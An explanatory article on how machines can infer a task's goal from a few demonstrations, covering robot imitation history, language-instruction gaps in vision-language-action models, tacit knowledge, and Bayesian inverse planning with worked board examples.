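# Learning Goals from a Few Demonstrations When They Are Hard to Put into Words

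## What does it mean to learn a goal from a few demonstrations?

Learning from demonstration, also called programming by demonstration or imitation learning, is a way of teaching a machine a task by showing it the task instead of writing a program for it. Calinon (2019), in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*, compares it to the way people and animals pick up skills by imitation. One problem in the field is to work out from one or a few examples what the demonstrator wanted to achieve, and to represent that goal in a form the machine can still use when its surroundings have changed.

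Suppose a flat board holds a square, a triangle and a circle. A person shows a robot five finished layouts. The shapes lie in different places each time, but the square is always diagonal to the triangle, above it and to its right. The robot then gets a board with the shapes somewhere else and must recreate that relation without being given the word "diagonal". Netanyahu, Du and colleagues (2024) used this task in simulation in *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling*. They define the relation as the centres of both shapes lying on the line y = x, with the square above and to the right of the triangle. The definition does not involve the circle. The model receives each layout as 21 numbers, seven per shape, which give the shape's position, size, angle and type.

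### Copying a movement and inferring a goal

Now suppose the robot has an arm. In one demonstration, the person guides it to pick up the square at (4, 1) and set it down at (2, 2), above and to the right of a triangle at (1, 1). The robot can store that movement and repeat it, but on the new board the square is at (1, 4) and the triangle is at (3, 3), so the gripper closes on bare board at (4, 1). Even if someone slid the square under the gripper in time, the arm would carry it to (2, 2), which is now below and to the left of the triangle. Setting the square down at (4, 4) would put it above and to the right of the triangle again, but that point may not appear in any of the demonstrations.

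A cleverer way to copy the demonstration is to put the square one unit to the right of the triangle and one unit up, which works on the new board. But measuring from the triangle, rather than from the circle or the edge of the board, is a guess about what matters, and a single demonstration gives no grounds for it. Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, call this the question of what to imitate. They separate it from the question of how to imitate, which is how a robot with its own limbs and limits can produce the result. A common way to work out what to imitate is to record the task several times under slightly different conditions and look for what stays the same.

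*One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) similarly distinguishes dexterity, which covers grasping and placing, from communication, which means conveying the task's intent. Demonstrations can leave that intent ambiguous, so the paper's claim that a demonstration can convey essentially any manipulation task unambiguously is too strong. Five layouts with both centres on the line y = x fit both the experimenters' definition and "up and to the right at 45 degrees, anywhere on the board" equally well. A triangle at (1, 3) would distinguish the two readings, but the examples include no such layout.

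Large neural networks still make the cruder mistake of returning to an object's old position. Vision-language-action models are robot controllers that turn camera images and a text instruction into movements. Several of them succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, but its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects barely moved. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects further. Two of the models, OpenVLA and pi0, dropped to zero success once the displacement passed 0.2 units, while the stronger pi0.5 still had some success up to roughly 0.4. The arm kept moving towards the place where the object had been in training. When the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing from the table, the gripper still closed where the bottle had been.

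In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) blame the data. People had demonstrated each LIBERO task 50 times in almost the same layout, so training did not push a network to distinguish an object from its location. They scattered the objects and recomputed the recorded movements to match. If T is the gripper's recorded pose (its position and orientation), O the object's original pose and O′ its new pose, the gripper's new pose is O′O⁻¹T. This is the three-dimensional version of measuring from the triangle. They also gave their policy an explicit list of where each object was. With objects moved, it succeeded in 53%, 51% and 94% of trials on three of the four task suites, where no earlier model on the benchmark's leaderboard had passed 20%. When they shuffled the listed positions but left the camera images correct, success on one suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which is good evidence that the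 policy uses object positions to choose its movements. Singh and Kanjilal work for the company behind the system and report a single training run. Their method also used 132,610 generated training trajectories, so it shows that varied data can stop a policy from simply replaying movements, but not how a machine could learn this from five examples.

### The vocabulary

A demonstration is one recorded example of someone doing a task, or of its finished result. Duan and colleagues write it as a sequence of observations and actions, (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂) and so on. The diagonal layouts show only results, without actions, so some of the methods below cannot use them. A goal specification is anything that defines what a system should achieve. It can be a sentence, a rule, a score, a list of numbers, or the examples themselves. The task concept is what all demonstrations of a task have in common and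 any new performance of it must share. In the board example, the task concept is the diagonal relation.

A policy is a function that chooses an action from what the system observes. The most direct way to get one from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current situation, much as an image classifier is trained to predict labels. The resulting policy tends to fail in situations unlike those in the recordings, such as the board with the triangle at (3, 3). Statisticians call this problem covariate shift.

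A reward function scores states or actions, and developers train a system to maximise it. For the diagonal task, the function could simply give 1 for a correct layout and 0 for any other. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from the demonstrated behaviour and searching for a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good choice.

A generative model produces new samples that resemble its training data, such as images, movements or layouts of shapes. There are two broad ways to adapt a model, generative or not, to an unseen task, which is one that was absent from its training data. Fine-tuning trains the model's weights further on data from the new task. In-context learning puts examples into the model's input without changing the weights. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while it is adapted to a new task.

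### Five forms of a learned goal

After a system processes the examples, it has to represent the goal in some form. Netanyahu and colleagues' conference slides list four: a policy, a reward, the demonstrated trajectories, and a vector. An older tradition in robotics adds readable rules.

| Form of the goal | What it needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| New policy weights | Recorded actions and a training run for each task; with few examples, also a policy trained beforehand on much other data | A policy ready to act, with no separate statement of the goal |
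| Reward function | A simulator or a robot on which to try actions, and rounds of reinforcement learning | A score for any state, which can train a policy |
| Readable rule | Definitions of terms such as "above", and a planner or ready-made movements to carry the rule out | A statement that a person can check and edit |
| Concept vector | A generative model trained beforehand on behaviours paired with descriptions, and usually a planner to act on its output | A list of numbers that makes the frozen model produce new cases of the task |
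| Raw demonstration in the prompt | A large model with broad prior training and room in its input | Behaviour straight away, for as long as the example stays in the input |

The diagonal task could take any of these forms. Written as a rule, it would be roughly that the square's coordinates both exceed the triangle's and both shapes lie near the line y = x. Netanyahu and colleagues used a test of this kind to grade their model's layouts, allowing a margin of twice the larger shape's radius. This goal is easy to put into words, which makes it a convenient test because anyone can check the answer. As a reward, it would be a number attached to every possible layout. If the goal were stored in new policy weights, nobody could find it by inspecting them. In a prompt, it would be just the five layouts, which would not be interpreted until the model acted on them.

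The concept vector is a list of numbers that represents a task concept and that the model takes as input. Netanyahu and colleagues first trained a generative model on about 11,000 layouts, each labelled with one of twelve relations such as "circle right of square" or "triangle above circle", none of which was a diagonal. They then froze the model and searched for the concept vector that would best account for the five diagonal layouts. The demonstrations did not need actions or labels.

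Each form has drawbacks. Netanyahu and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning needs less data than behaviour cloning but far more computing, because it trains a new policy in every round of the search, and that it must learn a new reward for each new task. Inverse planning, which infers the goal that would make the observed behaviour sensible, handles new scenes well but requires a planner, knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, and a set of possible goals to choose from. Billard and colleagues write that rules can capture hierarchy and loops but also require people to enter a lot of prior knowledge by hand.

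*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published by the robotics company Generalist AI in August 2026, compares prompts and weight updates as ways to teach one robot model ten short manipulation tasks, such as opening jars and unzipping pouches. With one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the prompt, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small updates to its weights, it succeeded 83% of the time. The updates used five minutes of data per task, about 50 demonstrations, so the gap reflects the extra examples as well as the difference in method.

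In every row of the table, someone did a lot of work before the first demonstration, whether writing definitions, building a simulator, or collecting training data. Five layouts can be enough only because of this earlier work.

### From the Unimate to one-shot imitation

The first industrial robots copied movements and nothing else. In 1954 the American inventor George Devol filed a patent for a programmable arm later called the Unimate, according to the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *The Invention of the Industrial Robot*. In *Programmed article transfer*, Devol explains how to teach the arm to unload nine cartons from a pallet. An operator moves the arm's head over the conveyor belt, then over the first carton, then down to it. At each stop, the machine records a code for the head's position on a magnetic drum, along with commands such as closing the gripper. To repeat the job, the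 machine moves the head until the code for its current position matches the next code on the drum. The patent is dated 13 June 1961, and General Motors had its first Unimate that year, according to The Henry Ford's *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961*.

Engineers call this method guiding, or teaching by showing. Lozano-Perez (1983), in *Robot Programming*, described it as the earliest and most widespread way to program a robot, but noted that the recording is one fixed sequence, with no loops, conditions or calculations. A fixed sequence is enough for spot welding and painting. It worked for other tasks because factories removed uncertainty from the robot's surroundings, using feeders that delivered each part to a known position. On the board, that would mean fixing the triangle at (1, 1). Lozano-Perez contrasted guiding with task-level programming, in which the user states where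 the objects should end up and software works out the motions. Task-level programming was still a research project in 1983, and it required complete geometric models of the robot and everything around it.

By then, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already taken a goal from an example. In the Copy Demo of 1970, the system viewed a small structure of white bricks and wedges through a camera and built a duplicate from spare parts, without anyone moving the arm for it. Winston's *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot* describes the steps. The software extracted a line drawing from the camera image, grouped the regions between the lines into solid bodies, worked out which bodies were on top of or in front of others, estimated positions and sizes, and planned the construction. Winston's *What's What* (1971) outlines the same modules. Creative Computing (1977) described the project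 alongside another laboratory's robot, which built its structure from a drawing, and one at Stanford that followed spoken directions.

The Copy Demo went a step beyond the Unimate by copying the result, but it treated everything in the example as part of the goal. If shown a diagonal layout, a system of that kind would rebuild all of it, including the circle. Winston's other program at MIT came closer to a task concept. From a series of drawings of arches and near misses, it formed a model of "arch" that held for other sizes and orientations, but it used the model only to recognise arches, not to build them.

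In the 1980s roboticists began to combine several demonstrations of one task. Billard and colleagues describe systems that cut each recording into steps and turned the steps into if-then rules. The rules used terms such as "close-to" and "grasp-object", whose numerical meaning people had to fix in advance. Work on these systems had slowed by the end of the decade, and researchers gradually turned to statistical learning to generalise from demonstrations.

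In 2017, Duan and colleagues observed that a robot that had learned to imitate one skill was no quicker to learn the next, and they trained a single network to take on new tasks from one demonstration. In training, the network receives one full demonstration and a single moment from another demonstration of the same task, and must predict the action taken at that moment. Because the blocks start in different places in the two demonstrations, the network has to extract what they share rather than replay the first. After training on many block-stacking tasks, it could use one demonstration of a new arrangement, such as four towers of two blocks each, to build that arrangement from new starting positions. It worked from the blocks' coordinates rather than camera images, and the new tasks were still stacking tasks. GEN-1.5, nine years later, works from video and was not trained on matched pairs.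 Generalist AI did not set out to make it able to learn from a demonstration in its prompt, and has only hypotheses about why it can.

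## When do words fail to describe a goal?

One sentence can describe the diagonal relation in the board example, but other goals are harder to state, for at least five reasons. The language may have no ready word for what the person wants, or only a vague one. A complete description may be so long that people leave most of it out. The person may be able to do the task without knowing what rule they follow. Or the words may be clear to another person but not to the robot. These problems need different remedies. Another sentence can clarify a vague word, but it does not help if the person cannot explain their own skill or the robot misreads that kind of sentence.

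### Movements and shapes without names

English has verbs for hopping and marching, but not for most of the ways a body can cross a room. The *GestuRe and ACtion Exemplar (GRACE) video database* contains clips of 26 unusual ones, under labels such as "mermaiding" and "crisscrossing". Viewers used an average of seven words to describe each movement. For "mermaiding", 79% mentioned "side", 58% mentioned "jump", and nobody used just one word. A long description does not always mean that English lacks a word, since fewer than a third of the viewers used "march" for the marching clip.

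People also describe body movements when they cannot tell what an action is. In *Differential contributions of body form, motion, and temporal information*, viewers often described body parts and how they moved instead of naming the action, especially for actions they identified less accurately (rank correlation of −0.58 for videos). Such descriptions leave out the goal of the movement.

A missing name is less of an obstacle when two people can talk to each other. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied this with tangram figures, silhouettes built from seven simple pieces. Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange her figures in the same order as the director's. Eight pairs each did this six times, with a new order each time.

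In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words per figure. By the sixth they used 8, and the number of times they spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the fourth round was calling it "the ice skater". The pairs put figures in the wrong place only 2% of the time.

The director and matcher worked out the short names together. The director offered a description, and the matcher accepted it, asked for more or suggested something else. Matchers asked for more on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier experiment in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 151 pairs worked with ten new tangrams, five of which were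 the target in every block and five only once. Speakers shortened their descriptions of the repeated figures in particular, and their partners became more accurate on those figures, so fatigue does not explain the shortening.

*A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports that, in a larger collection of these games, people picked the right tangram out of 12 about 80% of the time with dialogue and 77% without, compared with 8.33% for guessing. A robot that has to build the shape or perform the movement needs much more information than the people picking a card did. "The ice skater" is enough to find the right card, but nobody could cut that silhouette out of paper from the name alone.

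### Vague words

The instruction "cluster the cans in the corner" doesn't specify whether the cans should be against the walls or just near them. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, a box-packing study, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) found that some people who wrote about "clustering" objects around a corner always placed them against the walls, while others only put them nearby.

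People can usually describe a goal more exactly, but doing so takes more work. *Set It Up* (2025) gives the example of the request "Set up the table for a Chinese dinner of four people", which leaves the position of every bowl open. To be exact, someone would have to program the position and angle of each piece of dinnerware, and then write another program for a different style of dinner or number of guests. Hardly anyone asking for dinner would describe the layout in that much detail.

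### What people leave out

In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (VLA stands for vision-language-action), Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much people leave out of their instructions. Fifty students who had never operated a robot watched videos of a simulated robot completing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, packing food by colour and stacking blocks. For each video, they worked out what the robot's user had wanted and wrote what they would say to another person who could help with the same task. This gave 750 instructions.

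Xu and Wu divide each task into steps, and each step into three parts: an action, an object and a destination. They score an instruction on three measures:

- Coverage is the share of these parts that the instruction mentions at all.
- Groundedness is the share that it names outright, so that the listener does not have to work them out from the scene.
- Decomposition is the number of separately stated steps divided by the number of steps in the task.

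Suppose a yellow mug and a yellow bowl belong in the left bin, and a blue cup and a blue plate in the right bin. The task has four steps, each with an action, an object and a destination, which makes twelve parts. Someone says, "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin and the blue ones in the right bin." This mentions all twelve parts, so coverage is 12/12, or 1. It doesn't name any of the four objects, so the listener has to look for them, and groundedness is 8/12, or about 0.67. It states two steps instead of four, so decomposition is 0.5. "I want the objects sorted by color" scores far lower. It mentions only the objects, and not by name, so coverage is 0.33 and groundedness is 0. It states only one step, so decomposition is 0.25.

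The students' instructions had these average scores:

| Steps in the task | Words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Two | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

At nine words per step, a three-step task would take about 27 words, but the students used fewer than 16. On these longer tasks, they stated roughly one step for every five the robot had to perform.

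The students' instructions listed every step 63% of the time when a multi-step task had no simple rule or purpose behind it, but only 12% of the time when a rule such as "all the black objects" covered the whole task. RoboLab, the set of simulated tasks that Xu and Wu used, has only three multi-step tasks without such a rule or purpose, and all three involve just a banana and a Rubik's cube. Every longer task in the study therefore had one, so the fall in decomposition to 0.21 between short and long tasks reflects the kind of task as well as its length. Xu and Wu also had the students write to a person, because people might speak more literally to a robot. The scores may therefore overstate what users would leave out if they knew they were talking to a robot.

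### What the omissions cost a robot

Xu and Wu then tested pi0.5, the strongest of the three models in the earlier LIBERO-PRO tests, on 120 RoboLab tasks with ten attempts per instruction. A language model wrote these instructions following fixed patterns, so the experimenters could remove one kind of information at a time. The instructions sounded natural enough that when 20 other people saw one next to a student's, they picked out the student's 52.8% of the time, barely better than chance.

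When the instructions named every action, object and destination and listed every step, pi0.5 succeeded in 38.0% of attempts. Stating only the outcome, as in "The banana should be in the bowl", lowered the success rate by 4.5 percentage points. The rate fell by 11.1 points when the instructions left out the objects and destinations, and by 15.2 when they stated only the intent, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour. It fell by only 2.8 points when they described an object so that the robot had to find it in the scene.

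Merging steps in the instruction also lowered success rates. On tasks with several steps, pi0.5 succeeded 23.5% of the time when the instruction listed every step, 15.9% when it grouped objects under one verb, and 13.1% when it described the objects as a set. People shorten long tasks in a way that this model handles badly. Xu and Wu found the same pattern in two other models, pi0-FAST and Cosmos3-Edge.

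But most of the failures were not caused by missing information. Even with the fullest instructions, pi0.5 failed 62% of the time. When the instructions gave only an intent and named no actions, objects or destinations, it succeeded in 18.8% of attempts, perhaps because some scenes leave only one obvious thing to do. The fullest instructions therefore raised its success rate by about 19 points.

Some of the remaining failures depended on how the robot received its commands. When Xu and Wu gave the models the same complete instructions one step at a time, all three did better, and pi0-FAST rose from 8.2% to 19.5% on multi-step tasks. Returning the arm to its starting position between steps added another 11.8 points for pi0.5. Neither change gave the robot new information about the goal, so a demonstration that conveyed the goal perfectly would run into the same problems. The simulator did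 signal when each step was complete, which a real robot would have to detect for itself.

### Skills that people cannot explain

In all these tasks, the students could have written a complete instruction if they had taken the trouble, but with some skills, the person has no complete instruction to give. In *Tacit Knowing*, the philosopher Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep their balance without knowing how they do it, or even with an entirely wrong idea of how. Polanyi called this knowledge tacit. He explained that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on the small muscular acts without attending to them. Anyone who focused entirely on those acts would be unable to perform.

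Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) found in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* that people cannot report how they decide whether to run forwards or backwards to catch a ball. Most cannot describe how the angle of their gaze changes as the ball approaches, even though they use that angle to reach it.

Philosophers disagree about how separate skill is from factual knowledge. Well-known evidence that they are separate comes from the patient H.M., who lost the ability to retain new facts after an operation but apparently kept learning new motor skills. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* describes this evidence and, as its title suggests, rejects the conclusion that skill does not require factual knowledge. If that is right, skilled people have at least some knowledge they could pass on in words.

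For someone instructing a robot, it also matters whether the goal or the way of reaching it is hard to put into words. The cyclist and the catcher can easily say that they want to stay upright or catch the ball. They cannot state the control rule they use, but a robot with a different body would need its own rule anyway. Billard and colleagues describe this as the distinction between what to imitate and how to imitate.

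Polanyi's other main example, recognising a face, is closer to a tacit goal. We can pick out a friend at a glance, but any description we give would fit millions of other people. British police at the time built likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, and the picture was still only one clue among others. Similarly, someone who wants a robot to move in a certain style, or to arrange flowers so that they "look right", may recognise a good result without being able to list what makes it good.

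### Words that a person understands and a robot does not

A robot can also fail when the speaker knows exactly what they want and leaves nothing out. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots the same goals in different wordings. They tested three world-action models, which predict future camera images along with the robot's movements. One instruction was to move a mustard bottle so that it was to the right of a raisin box, and another was to move the bottle so that the box was to the left of it. Both describe the same arrangement, but the robots achieved a stable placement in 20 of 24 runs with the first wording and only 2 of 24 with the second.

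The full experiment had 864 runs, with 12 goals in four scenes. On average, describing the goal from the point of view of the object that stays put lowered the success rate by 12.2 percentage points. The effect reversed when the goal was to place a cube behind a bowl, so users could not rely on one way of phrasing goals. The scoring was also generous, because it checked the final arrangement but not which object had moved. In one run, the robot got the cube behind the bowl by moving the bowl.

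Some of the confusion arose before any movement began. Abbas and colleagues tested the models' language components separately on ten of the goals. FLUX 3 Action's component interpreted all ten correctly in the first kind of wording but only four in the second. In each of its six errors, it reversed the relation, for example by taking right to mean left. Cosmos3 Nano's component understood every instruction from text alone but misinterpreted two when it also received camera images. Abbas and colleagues do not claim that these errors caused the failed placements, since the tests did not involve controlling a robot.

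The language in robot training data offers a plausible explanation. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, examined several widely used collections and found that fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique. One collection, RT-1, has more than 3.7 million instructions, but only 577 different ones, using a total of 49 words. Fewer than 1% of the commands in the data contained a negation, such as a request for the apple that is not rotten. A robot trained on such data has had little practice with unusual phrasing, whatever its language model learned from ordinary text.

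Wanna and colleagues described the data but did not test whether more varied instructions would make robots better at following them. They also did not examine DROID, the dataset used for the final training of the models that Xu and Wu and Abbas and colleagues tested. Still, a user who says "the box is to the left of the bottle" has described the goal correctly, so better training, or rewording the instruction before it reaches the robot, could help without any demonstration.

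### Are some goals impossible to put into words?

When people say that a goal cannot be put into words, they may mean that no one could state it, that stating it would take too much effort, or that a particular robot would not interpret the description correctly. Demonstrations would be strictly necessary only in the first case.

*Point What You Mean* (2025) claims that language alone cannot specify with full clarity where to place an object on a bare tabletop or which object to choose from dense clutter, and it proposes drawing a box on the camera image instead. The claim is reasonable for everyday terms such as "left", "near" and "beside", which make up much of the spatial language in the robot's training data. But four numbers define the box, and a person could put them in a sentence, so language can specify the position. Reading out coordinates is slow, though, and a robot trained on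 everyday terms might not be able to use them.

Choreographers do describe dance in words, even though it seems hard to describe. For *Watching or Listening*, two dance teachers created 26-second dance phrases and described them in detail in ordinary words, covering the whole body, its parts, and their directions and timing. The descriptions are long for such short movements, and parts of them leave the dancer a lot to interpret. One instruction is to feel a wind from behind that shifts the dancer's weight forward. A trained dancer can turn that into a movement, but another dancer might move slightly differently.

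Linguists use the term codability for how easy something is to describe in a given language. *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* treats it as a matter of degree, and quotes the linguist Charles Hockett's view that languages differ less in what people can say in them than in what is "relatively easy to say". The tangram experiments fit this view well, since the silhouettes had no names at the start but became easy to talk about after a few rounds of conversation. A robot given a single written instruction has no such conversation, so a goal may seem impossible to describe only because the robot cannot ask a question.

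Tacit skills come closest to being impossible to put into words, but even then the limit applies to a particular speaker at a particular time. Ball players cannot report how they use their angle of gaze, but psychologists have worked it out and described it. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement might one day explain how cyclists balance, but he argued that cyclists can ride without that explanation. Someone who wants a robot to copy a skill before anyone has explained it may likewise have no practical choice but to demonstrate it.

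These cases show that a goal can be very hard to describe in words, sometimes too hard for the speaker to manage alone. None of them establishes that a goal is impossible to describe in principle.

Showing also has limits. Polanyi tells how the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only from a film of him walking. The photographs were accurate, but they left out what Fuchs needed to recognise the man. Polanyi also argues that teaching by example never fully defines what the pupil has to do. When a teacher points at instances of what they mean, the pupil still has to work out what those instances have in common.

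## How can a handful of examples single out one goal?

A handful of examples always fits more than one goal, so a learner needs a way to rank the goals that fit. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, provides one:

P(goal | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | goal) · P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how plausible a goal was before the demonstrations. The likelihood, P(demonstrations | goal), is how probable these demonstrations would be if the demonstrator had that goal. The learner multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 1. Each result is the goal's posterior, P(goal | demonstrations), which is how plausible the goal is after the demonstrations.

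### Scoring goals on a small board

Put the triangle at the centre of a five-by-five grid, which leaves 24 cells for the square. An offset of (1, 1) means one cell to the right of the triangle and one cell up. Suppose the learner considers three goals and finds them equally plausible at first. The square may have to be on either of the two diagonal lines through the triangle, in either of the two rows above it, or simply anywhere. ("Diagonal" is broader here than in the five layouts described earlier, where the square was always up and to the right.)

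Suppose also that the demonstrator picks at random among the cells that satisfy the goal. The probability of seeing the square at (1, 1) is then 1/8 if the goal is "diagonal", 1/10 if it is "above" and 1/24 if it is "anywhere". The equal priors cancel out, so the posterior for "diagonal" is 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.100 + 0.042), or 0.47. The demonstrator goes on to show the square at (2, 2), (−1, 1) and (1, −1):

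| Candidate goal | Cells | After (1, 1) | After (2, 2) | After (−1, 1) | After (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 8 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Above | 10 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Anywhere | 24 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The first three examples fit all three goals, but they favor "diagonal". If the square could go anywhere, the probability of all three examples landing on diagonal cells would be 1 in 27. Each example multiplies the odds of "diagonal" over "anywhere" by 24/8, or 3, and its odds over "above" by 10/8, or 1.25. This is an instance of the size principle, which says that when a narrow goal and a broad one both fit the examples, each example makes the narrow one more probable relative to the broad one.

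Psychologists often study the principle with the number game, in which people see a few numbers and guess which others belong with them. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 2 and 8, for which the principle favours "powers of two" over "even numbers". There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, not counting 1, so two examples favour the narrower concept by a factor of about 70. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found support for the principle in human judgements across varied datasets.

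The size principle depends on how the examples were produced. If someone placed squares on the board at random, without a goal in mind, and only afterwards said which layouts counted, a narrow goal that fit the examples would have no advantage over a broader one that also fit. All three candidates would stay at a probability of one third after three examples, and "diagonal" and "anywhere" would be tied after the fourth.

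### Better examples and better candidates

The fourth example in the table is more informative than the previous two together because it is below the triangle, which rules out "above". If the demonstrator had instead chosen another diagonal cell in the upper half, the posterior for "diagonal" would have risen only from 0.65 to 0.70. The learner would need 20 such examples to become as certain as it does with these four, and most would be repeats because the upper half has only four diagonal cells.

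The list of candidates matters at least as much. If we add "diagonal and above", which covers just those four cells, and give all four goals equal priors, the same three examples put the new candidate in the lead with 0.84, and "diagonal" drops from 0.65 to 0.10. The probability that the square may go at (1, −1), found by adding up the posteriors of the goals that allow that cell, also drops, from 0.67 to 0.11. Showing the square at (1, −1) still settles the question in favor of "diagonal", because it eliminates both the new candidate and "above".

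Repeating an example can mislead the learner. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares teaching "even numbers" with the examples 2, 2, 2 and with 2, 18, 202. A random draw from a finite set of even numbers, with repeats allowed, is equally likely to produce either sequence, but someone who saw the first would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". The same would happen on the board if the demonstrator put the square at (1, 1) three times and the learner's list included the single-cell goal "exactly one up and one to the right", which would then have a posterior of 0.98.

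A learner does not always need to choose one goal before acting. After the first three examples, (−2, 2) satisfies all four candidate goals, so a robot could put the square there without knowing which goal the person had in mind. It would have to choose between them only if all the upper diagonal cells were blocked.

### Reading a goal from movements

The board shows finished results, but most demonstrations also contain actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, apply Bayes' rule to these as well. Their version of inverse planning, the search for a goal that would make the observed behaviour sensible, takes the likelihood from a model of how the demonstrator chooses:

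P(action | situation, goal) ∝ exp(β · Q(situation, action))

Q, the value of an action for the goal, is the total reward the demonstrator can expect by taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. If every step has a reward of −1, an action that begins a five-step route to the goal has a Q of −5. The number β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the better action. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best one. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate actions gives the likelihood of the whole demonstration.

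The formula takes into account the options that the demonstrator passed up. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and paused the animation to ask which goal it was heading for. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that was a shortcut to goal B but not to goal A, so a dot heading for B would have gone through it. When the dot went round the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest steps suited both goals equally well.

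An inverse-planning model that allowed the dot's goal to change correlated 0.97 with people's ratings in this experiment. A much simpler rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96, because the two made similar predictions for most of the paths. They differed in cases like the gap, where the earlier part of the path mattered.

In another experiment, 23 people watched a dot make up to four trips and then predicted its route from a new starting point. People inferred that the dot wanted to stop somewhere on the way when the detour was long, and they became more confident when trips from different starting points passed through the same place. A model that allowed for such stops correlated 0.96 with their predictions, while one that allowed only a final destination correlated −0.03. These figures measure how well the models match people's guesses about animated dots,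 not how often the models or the people would be right about a real person. Varied examples help here again because a single detour could be an accident, but the same stop on several different routes probably isn't.

### When the demonstrator is clumsy

Suppose someone is sliding a square along a line with a tray at each end, and is heading for the left tray. A step to the right wastes one move and requires another to undo it, so the two steps differ in Q by 2. With β = 2, the person steps left 98% of the time, and with β = 0.5, 73% of the time.

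Now the person's hand slips, and the first step goes to the right. A learner that assumes β = 2 becomes 98% sure that the goal is the right-hand tray, while one that assumes β = 0.5 is only 73% sure. Later steps to the left would correct either learner, but a short demonstration may not have many. But a learner that assumes a very low β would learn little from careful demonstrators. Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a high β fits efficient paths very well and noisy ones very poorly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well and none closely.

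*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in small grid worlds. The experimenters simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and had the learner assume each of the four levels, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's reliability appeared to do less harm than overestimating it. The choice of β explained more of the variation in results when there were more demonstrations.

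A wrong β matters less if the learner can also adjust the size of the rewards. The formula depends only on the product of β and Q, so a learner that assumes half the true β can compensate by doubling every reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner with the wrong β can still recover a reward function that ranks policies in the right order. The learner with two trays can't rescale its rewards because its candidate goals are fixed, so a wrong β leads to misplaced confidence.

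People also make mistakes that are not random. Someone who views the board at an angle might always set the square down a little too far left, and a learner that expects only random slips would become more certain of the wrong position with every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when demonstrators' behaviour fits a slightly different reward from their real one, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that random noise cannot explain all the ways people fall short of the best choice, and calls for richer models of human reasoning.

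Sometimes the demonstrator looks clumsy only because the right goal is missing from the list. In the maze experiment, the model that allowed only one fixed destination matched people best with β = 0.5, because it had to treat every detour as a mistake. The model that allowed changes of goal could explain many of the same detours as deliberate, and its best β was 2.

### Showing a task and simply doing it

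The demonstrators so far have either picked examples at random or just pursued their goal. People behave differently when they know that someone is trying to learn from them. Ho and colleagues had 58 people move around a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or took away two points, which makes eight possible sets of rules, and the experimenters told everyone which colours were safe. Half the participants played only for points. The other half also knew that a partner would watch their moves, without seeing the points, and then play on a different grid. These participants would earn the partner's points as well as their own.

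The people who were just playing took direct routes. Those who were teaching crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when there were plain white ones nearby, and looped back and forth between safe tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the players, but scored about the same number of points. In a separate experiment, where the goal was one of three places on a grid, people who were teaching took a route that ruled out the other places early in an average of 1.82 out of 3 cases, compared with 1.05 for the others, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway.

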